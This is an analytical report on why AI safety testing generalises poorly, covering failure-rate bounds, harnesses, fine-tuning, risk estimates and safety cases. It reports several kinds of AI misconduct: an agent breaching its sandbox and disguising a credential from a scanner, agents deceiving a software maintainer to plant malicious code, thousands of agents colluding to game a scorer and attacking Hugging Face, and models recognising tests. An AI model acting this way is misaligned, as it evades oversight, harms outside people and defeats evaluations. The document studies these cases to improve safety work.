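One response is to test only what has changed. If engineers could prove that an update affects only one request in a million, they could concentrate on those requests and rely on the old record for the rest. This can work for conventional software with clearly separated parts. But retraining a language model usually changes weights that contribute to every answer, so engineers have no obvious part to isolate. They can run both versions on the same requests and compare the answers, but if they find no dangerous difference in n requests, the same 3/n bound applies as in any other test.

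A developer's good record of updates also gives some evidence about a new version, but it sets only a loose limit on the risk. Suppose that the assistant has had 36 monthly updates, and none has introduced a fault serious enough to show up within a month. If each update counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad updates is about 8%, or roughly one bad update a year. Applying this limit to future updates also assumes that they will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the next one gives the assistant a new tool or a much more capable model.

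Fixing a fault is an update too. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work by Peter Bishop showing that operators can limit the expected number of failures over a system's life if they correct the software whenever they discover a failure. In the simplest case, engineers remove each fault after it causes one failure, so the total number of failures can't exceed the number of faults. That reasoning suits programs in which engineers can find and rewrite the faulty lines. Retraining a network on an example of a failure may correct that example but leave similar ones, and it may create new faults.

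Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a small share of users first. If 1% of the assistant's traffic goes to the new version, a day without a severe failure covers a million requests and gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate. A day's trial would probably expose an update that caused severe failures once in 100,000 requests, and the operator could return everyone to the old version. But an update that caused them once in a billion requests would almost certainly pass, and at full traffic it would cause a severe failure about every ten days.

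## Why good behaviour in known uses may not carry over to more advanced ones

A deployed system can also become less safe without any update when people start using it for something new. An assistant that has answered questions well for a year may then get access to a company's email and payment systems. Its weights are the same, but its good record covers only answering questions.

### What an old record leaves open

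Suppose that an operator has good evidence that the assistant fails with a probability of at most p on the kinds of request it has handled so far. A share w of its requests then starts to be of a kind that nobody has tested. If those requests fail with probability q, the overall failure probability is at most

(1 − w)p + wq

The record contains no information about q. Without other evidence, the only safe assumption is that q could be as high as 1, which gives

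(1 − w)p + w

If w is 1% in the running example, the bound can't fall below 1%, however small p is. A million requests a day would have no certified limit on their chance of a severe failure.

The bound allows for all of those requests failing, which nobody would expect, because it measures only what the evidence rules out. The new requests also don't need to be as safe as the old ones for the assistant to meet its target. If the old uses take up half of the permitted failures, the new requests could fail about 100 times as often as the old ones. But the operator would need a reason to believe that q is below about one in 700 million, and the old record alone cannot provide one.

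The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a new kind of request. Almost every request uses new wording, but what matters is whether the model handles it in the same way as earlier ones, which is hard to know when the model is opaque. One of the small models in the previous section often failed a maths question when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, though a person would consider it the same kind of question with any other fraction. Operators have to judge similarity without seeing how the model processes requests, and some changes in use make this especially difficult.

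### Better harnesses and tools

A new harness can suddenly make a model much more capable. The next table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, in two harnesses that ARC Prize used in September 2026. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses features, designed by OpenAI for its own models, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

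| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every setting. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have concluded that it was bad at these games, even though the same weights solved nearly all of them in the other harness.

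OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

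These results matter for safety because some safety arguments rely on a model being unable to carry out a dangerous task, in which case an operator may not need to know whether it would be willing to. A better harness can undermine such an argument without any change to the model's weights. Testers can reduce the problem by using the best harness they have, but they cannot test with harnesses that don't exist yet. The model may also add to its own tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games.

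A harness can also make a system safer. OpenAI found that production settings could reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold. A system may therefore show more or less capability or restraint in a new harness than in the one where it was tested.

### Longer tasks

An agent that works for a week takes many more steps than one that works for ten minutes. If each step carries a probability s of an unauthorised action, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such action in N steps is

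1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one is 0.05% in a 50-step test task. In a 20,000-step task the chance is 18%, even though the agent is equally careful at each step.

In practice, s may rise as the task goes on. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It also describes an unusually persistent internal model, designed to work by itself for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they would stop and return to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it.

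In one internal evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. On another occasion, it disguised a login credential so a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user what it was doing.

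OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures. In the first case, a test that stopped the model after half an hour would have recorded no sandbox breach. In the second, a check on individual actions could have missed the failure, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make a similar argument about conversations. A user can spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages, and misleading material that an assistant saves to memory in one session can influence what it does in later ones. Their survey of risks does not estimate how common these failures are. But the risks are a good reason to test whole conversations and tasks, since a system can pass every test of individual messages and still fail over a longer exchange.

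### Wider permissions

Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. A person can ignore a bad command suggested by a chat assistant, but an agent with permission to run commands may carry it out before anyone has seen it.

OpenAI found a mild example when it replayed some of the long-running model's earlier sessions with new safeguards in place. Every command on the machine was hanging, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out, and OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity. The same command could have been a severe failure if the model had had an administrator's permissions on a hospital's servers. An operator who counts only severe failures may therefore overlook errors that were harmless only because the system could do little. It makes sense to review an agent's minor errors before widening its permissions, and to ask what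 each error would have done under the new permissions.

Internet access is a permission too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation to let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Most went as intended, but in ten an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

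AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Some tasks were misconfigured and appeared to the agents to have no permitted solution. This probably contributed to the misbehaviour, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

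Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. The rate of nine in 43 does not come from independent trials, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used.

### Many copies acting together

Evaluators often test one agent at a time, but an operator may run thousands of copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A test of a single copy would probably show nothing wrong. If 1,200 copies work separately, on average about one will find a way out. If they can share what they learn, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out and all the others can follow.

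In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

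The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the evaluation. METR found that most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained it.

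Some agents did things in a group that they had hesitated to do alone. One was reluctant to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated the message as permission and continued.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from legitimate training. It had trained agents to divide work on a shared task using an approved tool, and this behaviour apparently generalised to agents with separate tasks and no such tool. Good performance in the approved setting did not reveal the problem, because the same skill was useful in both settings.

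### How far the 2026 incidents apply to public products

None of these cases involved a public product in its normal configuration, as the next table shows.

| Case | Models | Setting | Safeguards | What earlier testing had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal only | Limited internal use and evaluation | Monitoring and a sandbox, without the later checks on whole tasks | Persistence in getting around restrictions |
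| Hugging Face attack | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal evaluation | Production safeguards off | Large-scale cooperation between agents on separate tasks |
| AISI's tests | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Government evaluation | Developers' cybersecurity filters off, internet access on | Deception of real people in pursuit of a task |

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* attributes the attack to failed safeguards in a research set-up, and doesn't take it as a sign that rogue agents are about to take over.

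That seems a fair reading, and it limits what the incidents show about ordinary chat assistants. They provide no failure rate for public products, but they do disprove the claim that a model with alignment training will behave well in any setting. They are also a reason not to assume that a product would stay as safe if its filters failed or were removed.

Companies often put their own models to more advanced uses than their customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers may run versions that comply with any request, let them change experimental code and start training runs, and connect them to other AI systems. A model's good behaviour with the public is little evidence of how it would behave in these conditions. Internal systems also tend to change continuously, so an assessment can soon be out of date. California's SB 53 requires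 developers to summarise their internal use every quarter, but it does not define which changes between reports they must disclose.

In late September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the evaluations companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how they use it themselves (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). By then, OpenAI had disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months, so the changes it made after July had evidently not solved the problem.

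### Further training by customers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers usually do this to improve the model at one task, and they test it on that task. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the original model's record is no longer reliable evidence of how it will behave, even on familiar requests.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned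 model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity.

Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they changed the training requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect largely disappeared, although the assistant's code was just as insecure. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code, as well as how to write it.

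Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many models, using incorrect advice, tasks that reward cheating, and even data in which each example looks harmless. But the rates in these studies are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues point out that many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, some fewer than ten, and use another language model to score the answers. The measured rate depends on which model scores the answers and which scores count as misaligned. A high rate may also be partly due to the model becoming less competent.

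To get a more reliable measurement, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. They also compared each fine-tuned model with the original. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

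The control models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, which is strong evidence that the bad answers in the training data caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself. However, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways, so that rate is a poor guide to which safeguards a fine-tuned model needs. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

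Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could reverse the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varied considerably between questions. Activations from before the fine-tuning helped to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers may be able to focus their tests on the questions most likely to get such answers.

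Fine-tuning by customers can also make a model less safe without causing emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own support conversations may therefore need to repeat general safety tests, even if the new version answers support questions perfectly.

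Known remedies reduce emergent misalignment but do not remove it, and some only hide it. A model whose misalignment is hidden passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in certain contexts, so a customer could wrongly conclude that it has been fixed.

### Tests that a model recognises

A clean test result can mislead if misbehaviour is hidden or if the model can tell that it is being tested. The rising awareness scores of recent Claude models suggest that models increasingly recognise tests, which undermines the assumption that test and use are alike. Even if testers draw their prompts at random from real conversations, the model may notice other signs of a test, such as an empty mailbox or a made-up company.

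Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests reveal how it behaves in real use. After n clean tests, the zero-failure bound then becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 300 count as evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on its failure rate in use, however many tests it passes. Testers usually do not know what share of tests the model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

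The problem may be worse for more advanced uses, because they are harder to imitate. Testers can easily copy a short question about tax, but a convincing copy of a month's work at a bank would need years of old files and colleagues who reply to messages, which would be very expensive. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that good behaviour under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring may not generalise to another. A model that recognises tests could behave differently in real use even if the task stayed the same.

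Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought a great deal about how the evaluation would score them, and this drove much of their misbehaviour. In AISI's case, investigators do not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that mistakes real people for characters in a test may harm them in ways it would otherwise avoid. Those people would be harmed all the same, even though the test would overstate how often the agent would knowingly harm people.

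### Reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over

A sceptic could reply that all useful behaviour in a language model already depends on generalisation. Developers' training examples cover a tiny fraction of what people ask, but assistants handle most other requests acceptably and refuse many harmful ones that no trainer wrote down. If assistants showed restraint only on requests in the training examples, they would have failed in public long ago.

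The 2026 incidents also include examples of restraint. Most of AISI's runs involved no unauthorised action. On OpenAI's message board, some agents concluded that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training can make this restraint more durable. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model stayed within its limits through longer tasks. OpenAI also found that improvements on tests derived from real incidents carried over to safer behaviour in use. Both claims are based on OpenAI's own account.

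Even a weak assumption about similarity makes a huge difference to the bound. Suppose that the new requests are at most k times as likely to fail as the old ones. The overall failure probability is then at most

(1 − w)p + wkp = p × (1 + w(k − 1))

If 1% of requests are new and each is 10 times as risky as a familiar one, the overall risk is only 9% higher than if all requests were familiar. If each is 100 times as risky, the overall risk roughly doubles. For many new requests, such as questions about a tax form that came out last week, the multiple is plausibly small, because the assistant still produces text in a chat window and a person decides what to do with it.

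A small k is harder to defend for an agent that gains new tools, works for days or cooperates with hundreds of others. The long-running model kept searching for a way out where its predecessors had stopped. If k is 10,000, the overall risk is about 100 times the old risk. Assuming a small k is therefore more reasonable for requests that operators have less reason to worry about.

Staged release, also called iterative deployment, replaces some of this guesswork with evidence. The developer gives a small group access to a new use, watches what happens and expands access only if it goes well. In a recent example, OpenAI limited and monitored internal use of its long-running model, paused access when problems appeared, and built new tests and safeguards based on what it had seen. One safeguard monitors a whole task and can pause it for the user to review. OpenAI then restored limited access,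 and in the several weeks from then to 20 July 2026 it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Launching a new use in stages can limit the number of severe failures. Suppose the use would attract a million requests a day and cause a severe failure about once in every 10,000 requests. Launching it to everyone would cause about 100 severe failures on the first day. If the operator instead allows 1,000 requests, then 10,000, then 100,000, and stops at the first failure, the use has about a 90% chance of passing the first stage, a 37% chance of passing the second if it gets there, and almost no chance of passing the third. The operator would usually stop it after a single severe failure.

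Staging, like the gradual release of an update, is much less effective against very rare failures. If a new use handles a million requests a day for a year without a severe failure, the zero-failure bound still allows about three severe failures a year from that use alone.

The calculation also assumes that the operator notices each failure at once and can contain the damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had submitted to GitHub, but other participants had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited them. This did no harm because the results were only a faster way to train a small model, but private data or malicious code would have been just as hard to take back.

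The earliest stages can be dangerous too. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, before any release of the research model mainly responsible for it. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI now sends automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers. It expects them to pause the activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

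## How risk estimates and safety cases combine incomplete evidence

An operator deciding whether to allow a new use usually has some test results, a record from older uses and perhaps a partial explanation of how the model works. None of these is enough by itself. Other industries have established methods for combining such evidence into a risk estimate, which is a number, or a safety case, which is an argument that other people can check.

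### How nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to measure their frequency by counting. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers instead break each possible accident into steps that are common enough to measure. They list the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree for each one, with a branch wherever a safety system could work or fail.

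Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. It needs electricity to cool the reactor, so backup generators should start. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core until power returns. If the pump fails too, staff have to restore power before the fuel overheats. The tree below uses round numbers chosen for illustration.

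| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (99%) | – | – | Safe | 0.0495 |
| Fail (1%) | Works (95%) | – | Safe | 0.000475 |
| Fail (1%) | Fails (5%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 0.0000225 |
| Fail (1%) | Fails (5%) | No (10%) | Core damage | 0.0000025 |

The last row is 0.05 × 1% × 5% × 10%, or one accident in 400,000 years. Each percentage is a conditional probability. The pump's 5%, for example, is its chance of failing when the generators have already failed, which may be higher than usual if the same storm damaged both. Engineers repeat this calculation for every other starting event and add up the frequencies of the branches that end in core damage. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, that adds 0.000001 accidents a year, and the total rises to one accident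 in about 290,000 years.

The 1% for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear engineers combine the two kinds of tree. If the plant has two generators that each fail to start 5% of the time, and they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. But they may share a fuel tank, and if contaminated fuel stops both of them 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%, with three quarters of the risk coming from the shared cause. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have given far too low a figure.

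### A four-factor estimate for an AI assistant

The same method can produce an estimate for the assistant in the running example, which handles 36.5 billion requests a year and should cause fewer than one severe failure in that time. In one scenario, someone asks for help with a serious crime, the model gives it, the filter misses the answer, and the person uses the answer to cause a death or large, irreversible damage. Suppose the operator knows the probability of each of these four steps only to within a factor of ten.

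| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that seek such help | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the model gives it | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the filter misses the answer | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the person then causes severe harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Product: severe failures per request | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Severe failures per year | 0.000365 | 3.65 |

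The higher product is 10,000 times the lower one. The assistant would cause one severe failure in about 2,700 years at the low end and nearly four a year at the high end. The operator's limit of one a year falls within that range, so the operator can't tell from the estimate whether the assistant meets it. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one failure in 27 years, which would look reassuring if the operator published it without the range.

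The chance that all four factors are near their high estimates at once depends on whether the operator's errors are related. Suppose each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. If the four errors are independent, the chance that the true rate is above one failure a year is only about 0.4%. If they all go the same way, perhaps because the operator has underestimated how skilled and determined such people are, the chance is about 14%.

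### What AI risk estimates lack

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a generator fails to start from a long history of start-up tests at many plants. AI developers have few comparable base rates. Ziosi and colleagues note that some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. For more familiar harms, the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and developers disclose little about how people use their models. Any measured rate would also apply to a model that the developer may replace within months.

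The barriers are also less independent. A model and its filter can fail on the same unusual request, and a criminal can keep rewording a request until it gets past both. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will. A simple program might make that many attempts in an afternoon, and an estimate based on single attempts would miss this risk.

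A risk estimate leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed. If the listed scenarios add up to 0.1 severe failures a year and a missing one causes two a year, the total will be about 20 times too low, even if every number in the report is correct. Reactor designers can miss scenarios too, but they know what every part of the plant is for. To list every scenario before July 2026, an analyst of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have had to imagine that agents with separate tasks would find one another on an unauthorised message board and plan an attack together.

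Analysts also lack measurements of how a model's capabilities translate into harm. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests measure what a model can do, not how much risk it creates. Analysts cannot infer from a high score on virology questions how much more likely someone with access to the model is to produce a dangerous virus. The tests can also understate capability, because developers may allow the model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than it will have in use.

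Even with a good estimate, judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a limit to compare it with. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic aircraft accidents may happen. AI companies mostly choose their own limits, and state them as levels of capability instead of probabilities of harm. They also tend to judge each type of risk separately. If five types of misuse of an assistant each caused an average of 0.3 severe failures a year, each would fall within a limit of one a year, but together they would cause 1.5.

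### Models that rely on expert judgement

Some researchers are building quantitative models of AI risk despite the incomplete evidence. Ziosi and colleagues review several from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the hardest steps in typical cyberattacks and estimated how far AI would lower the cost of each. Wisakanto and colleagues borrowed techniques from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and worked forwards from a model's capabilities and backwards from possible harms. They also tried to account for how a harm can grow as it spreads through society.

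Murray and colleagues' method most closely resembles a nuclear risk assessment. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, splits each into a sequence of events and estimates the quantities that determine its risk in a world without AI. The analyst then uses benchmark results and other indicators as indirect evidence of how AI changes each quantity, and combines the results statistically into an overall estimate. Barrett and colleagues have used the method to build nine models of cybersecurity risk.

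A simplified case shows how such a model works. Criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Suppose that without AI they make 5,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is

5,000 × 2% × $200,000 = $20 million

AI could help the criminals collect email addresses and write more convincing messages. If an expert thinks that this would raise the number of attacks by half and the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes

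7,500 × 3% × $200,000 = $45 million

so AI adds $25 million. A more sceptical expert might expect 6,000 attacks with a success rate of 2.2%, which adds $6.4 million. Another might expect both numbers to double, which adds $60 million. The arithmetic is easy, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which expert is right.

Analysts often collect such judgements with the Delphi method. Experts give their estimates separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This exposes misunderstandings and keeps a confident speaker from dominating the discussion, but it cannot correct an assumption that all the experts share. Experts also can't learn from their mistakes in predicting AI catastrophes the way weather forecasters do when they find out the next day whether it rained.

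The way analysts combine expert estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If three experts put the probability of an event at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100, the ordinary average is about one in 300, which mostly reflects the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which weights the three equally by averaging their powers of ten, is one in 10,000. Reporting either figure alone would hide that the experts disagree by a factor of 10,000.

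Ziosi and colleagues think expert judgement may be necessary for estimating rare and severe risks, but that its limits in AI have been studied too little. They also warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers. Words avoid false precision, but two companies that both report a "moderate" risk can mean very different things.

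### What a direct measurement can add

A randomised trial can replace some of this judgement with data. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial testing whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They randomly assigned 153 novices either to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or to one that had only the internet.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. These numbers are so small that the comparison can show little by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of the individual tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with effects ranging from AI making novices about a quarter less successful to making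 them more than two and a half times as successful.

The trial makes a tenfold improvement at a typical task very unlikely for these models and these users, which no benchmark score could have done. If a risk analyst's range for this factor had previously been tenfold, the trial would narrow it to about 3.5-fold. But if three other factors each still had a tenfold range, the highest and lowest final estimates would differ by about 3,500-fold.

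A more precise trial would be expensive. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also left out experienced biologists, who may benefit from AI differently.

By the time the results appeared, the models in the trial were more than half a year old. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic began using an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company that same month. Anthropic ran its own trial with a version of that model without safeguards. Some participants worked on virology protocols with it, some with the older Opus 4.6 and some without AI. Developers can repeat shorter trials like this one for each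 important model, but a full laboratory trial takes months, so they will often have to decide about a new model based on a trial of an old one.

### What a safety case contains

Risk estimates and trials can both serve as evidence in a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Lee and colleagues define the three usual elements: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which establishes relevant facts, such as test results; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

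For example, a company might want to claim that the AI agent it uses to pay invoices is acceptably safe for that job. It breaks this claim into five smaller ones. For each one, it looks for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to make a payment that nobody approved | 3,000 test invoices without such an attempt | The model recognised the tests |
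| The harness blocks every payment without a valid approval code | A formal proof about the permission software | The agent can edit the file that lists the valid codes |
| A monitor catches attempts to get round the block | Trials with staged attempts | Real attempts look different from staged ones |
| Staff can stop the agent and recover a payment on the same day | Rehearsals with the company's bank | Nobody is on duty at weekends |
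| The invoices in use resemble those in the tests | A comparison with last year's invoices | The company begins to buy from abroad |

Some defeaters have a simple remedy. The company can move the list of codes to a computer that the agent cannot reach, and put someone on duty at weekends. It may have no good answer to other defeaters, such as the possibility that the model recognised the tests. It should leave those doubts in the safety case, where the person who approves the agent can see them.

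The table also shows why a proof or a run-time monitor is rarely a complete safety case. Even a perfect proof about the permission software would not cover a fraudulent invoice that a careless employee approved.

### How confidence combines

Suppose that the company's argument works only if all five claims are true, and that it is 95% confident in each. If the doubts about the claims are independent, its confidence in all five is

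0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Confidence in the whole set can be slightly lower than this. If no two claims can be false together, the five 5% doubts add up to 25%, which leaves 75%. Confidence can also be as high as 95% if all the doubts come from a single shared assumption, so that the claims are either all true or all false. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the company can defend only the 75% figure.

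These percentages measure confidence in the argument. If one of the claims were false, the agent might still be safe, but the company could no longer use this argument to show it.

Larger safety cases need much more confidence in each part. Being 95% confident that five independent claims are all true requires about 99% confidence in each. With 50 necessary claims, 99% confidence in each would give only about 61% confidence in the whole case if the claims were independent, and possibly as little as 50% if they were not. Breaking a claim into smaller pieces makes it easier to check, but each extra piece is another place where the argument can fail.

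Separate arguments for the same conclusion can increase confidence in it. Suppose one argument is that the agent's permissions prevent it from making a large unauthorised payment, and another is that the bank would refuse one. If the company is 80% confident in each and its doubts about them are independent, it can be 96% confident that at least one holds. If both depend on the same list of approved suppliers, and someone could tamper with that list, the second argument may add nothing, leaving confidence at 80%.

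### Safety cases for neural networks and advanced AI

Engineers developed safety cases for systems with precise specifications and known types of failure. Lee and colleagues trace how others have adapted them to machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote templates for autonomous vehicles, including one for sensors that use machine learning. Kaur and colleagues added standard arguments for deep networks based on robustness tests. These templates help engineers remember what to argue, but they do not supply the evidence. For example, a template may include a place for evidence that a vision network is robust, but the verifiers that could provide it still work only for limited networks and properties.

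*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. One common argument, called an inability argument, is that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for inability arguments in cybersecurity, with tests of the model's capabilities as the main evidence. These arguments become harder to make as models improve, and a better harness can suddenly invalidate them. If an inability argument fails, the developer has to argue that the model will not do the task or that something else will stop it.

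Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more capable models, without the detailed measurements a full case would need. The company considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". Its ideal is a clear argument that people can check and that sets an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Such a limit has the same problem as the four-factor estimate, because it requires numbers that nobody has yet measured well.

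Lee and colleagues offer standard patterns for several difficulties that are common in AI. One difficulty is that there is often no correct answer to check a system's output against. The pattern for this is to compare the system with whatever people used before and argue that it is no worse. This is practical for systems like the one in their case study, which a government uses to evaluate tenders. But they acknowledge that nobody may ever have certified the old system as safe. Comparing average quality could also miss a rare type of failure that the old system did not have.

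Lee and colleagues propose another pattern for systems that keep changing. Developers would update the safety case automatically from tests and monitoring, an independent body would check it, and a registry would keep every approved version. For the agent described earlier that loosened its own checks in three small edits, a case that recorded the original permissions would have shown after the third edit that its claims were out of date.

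### The risk reports that developers publish

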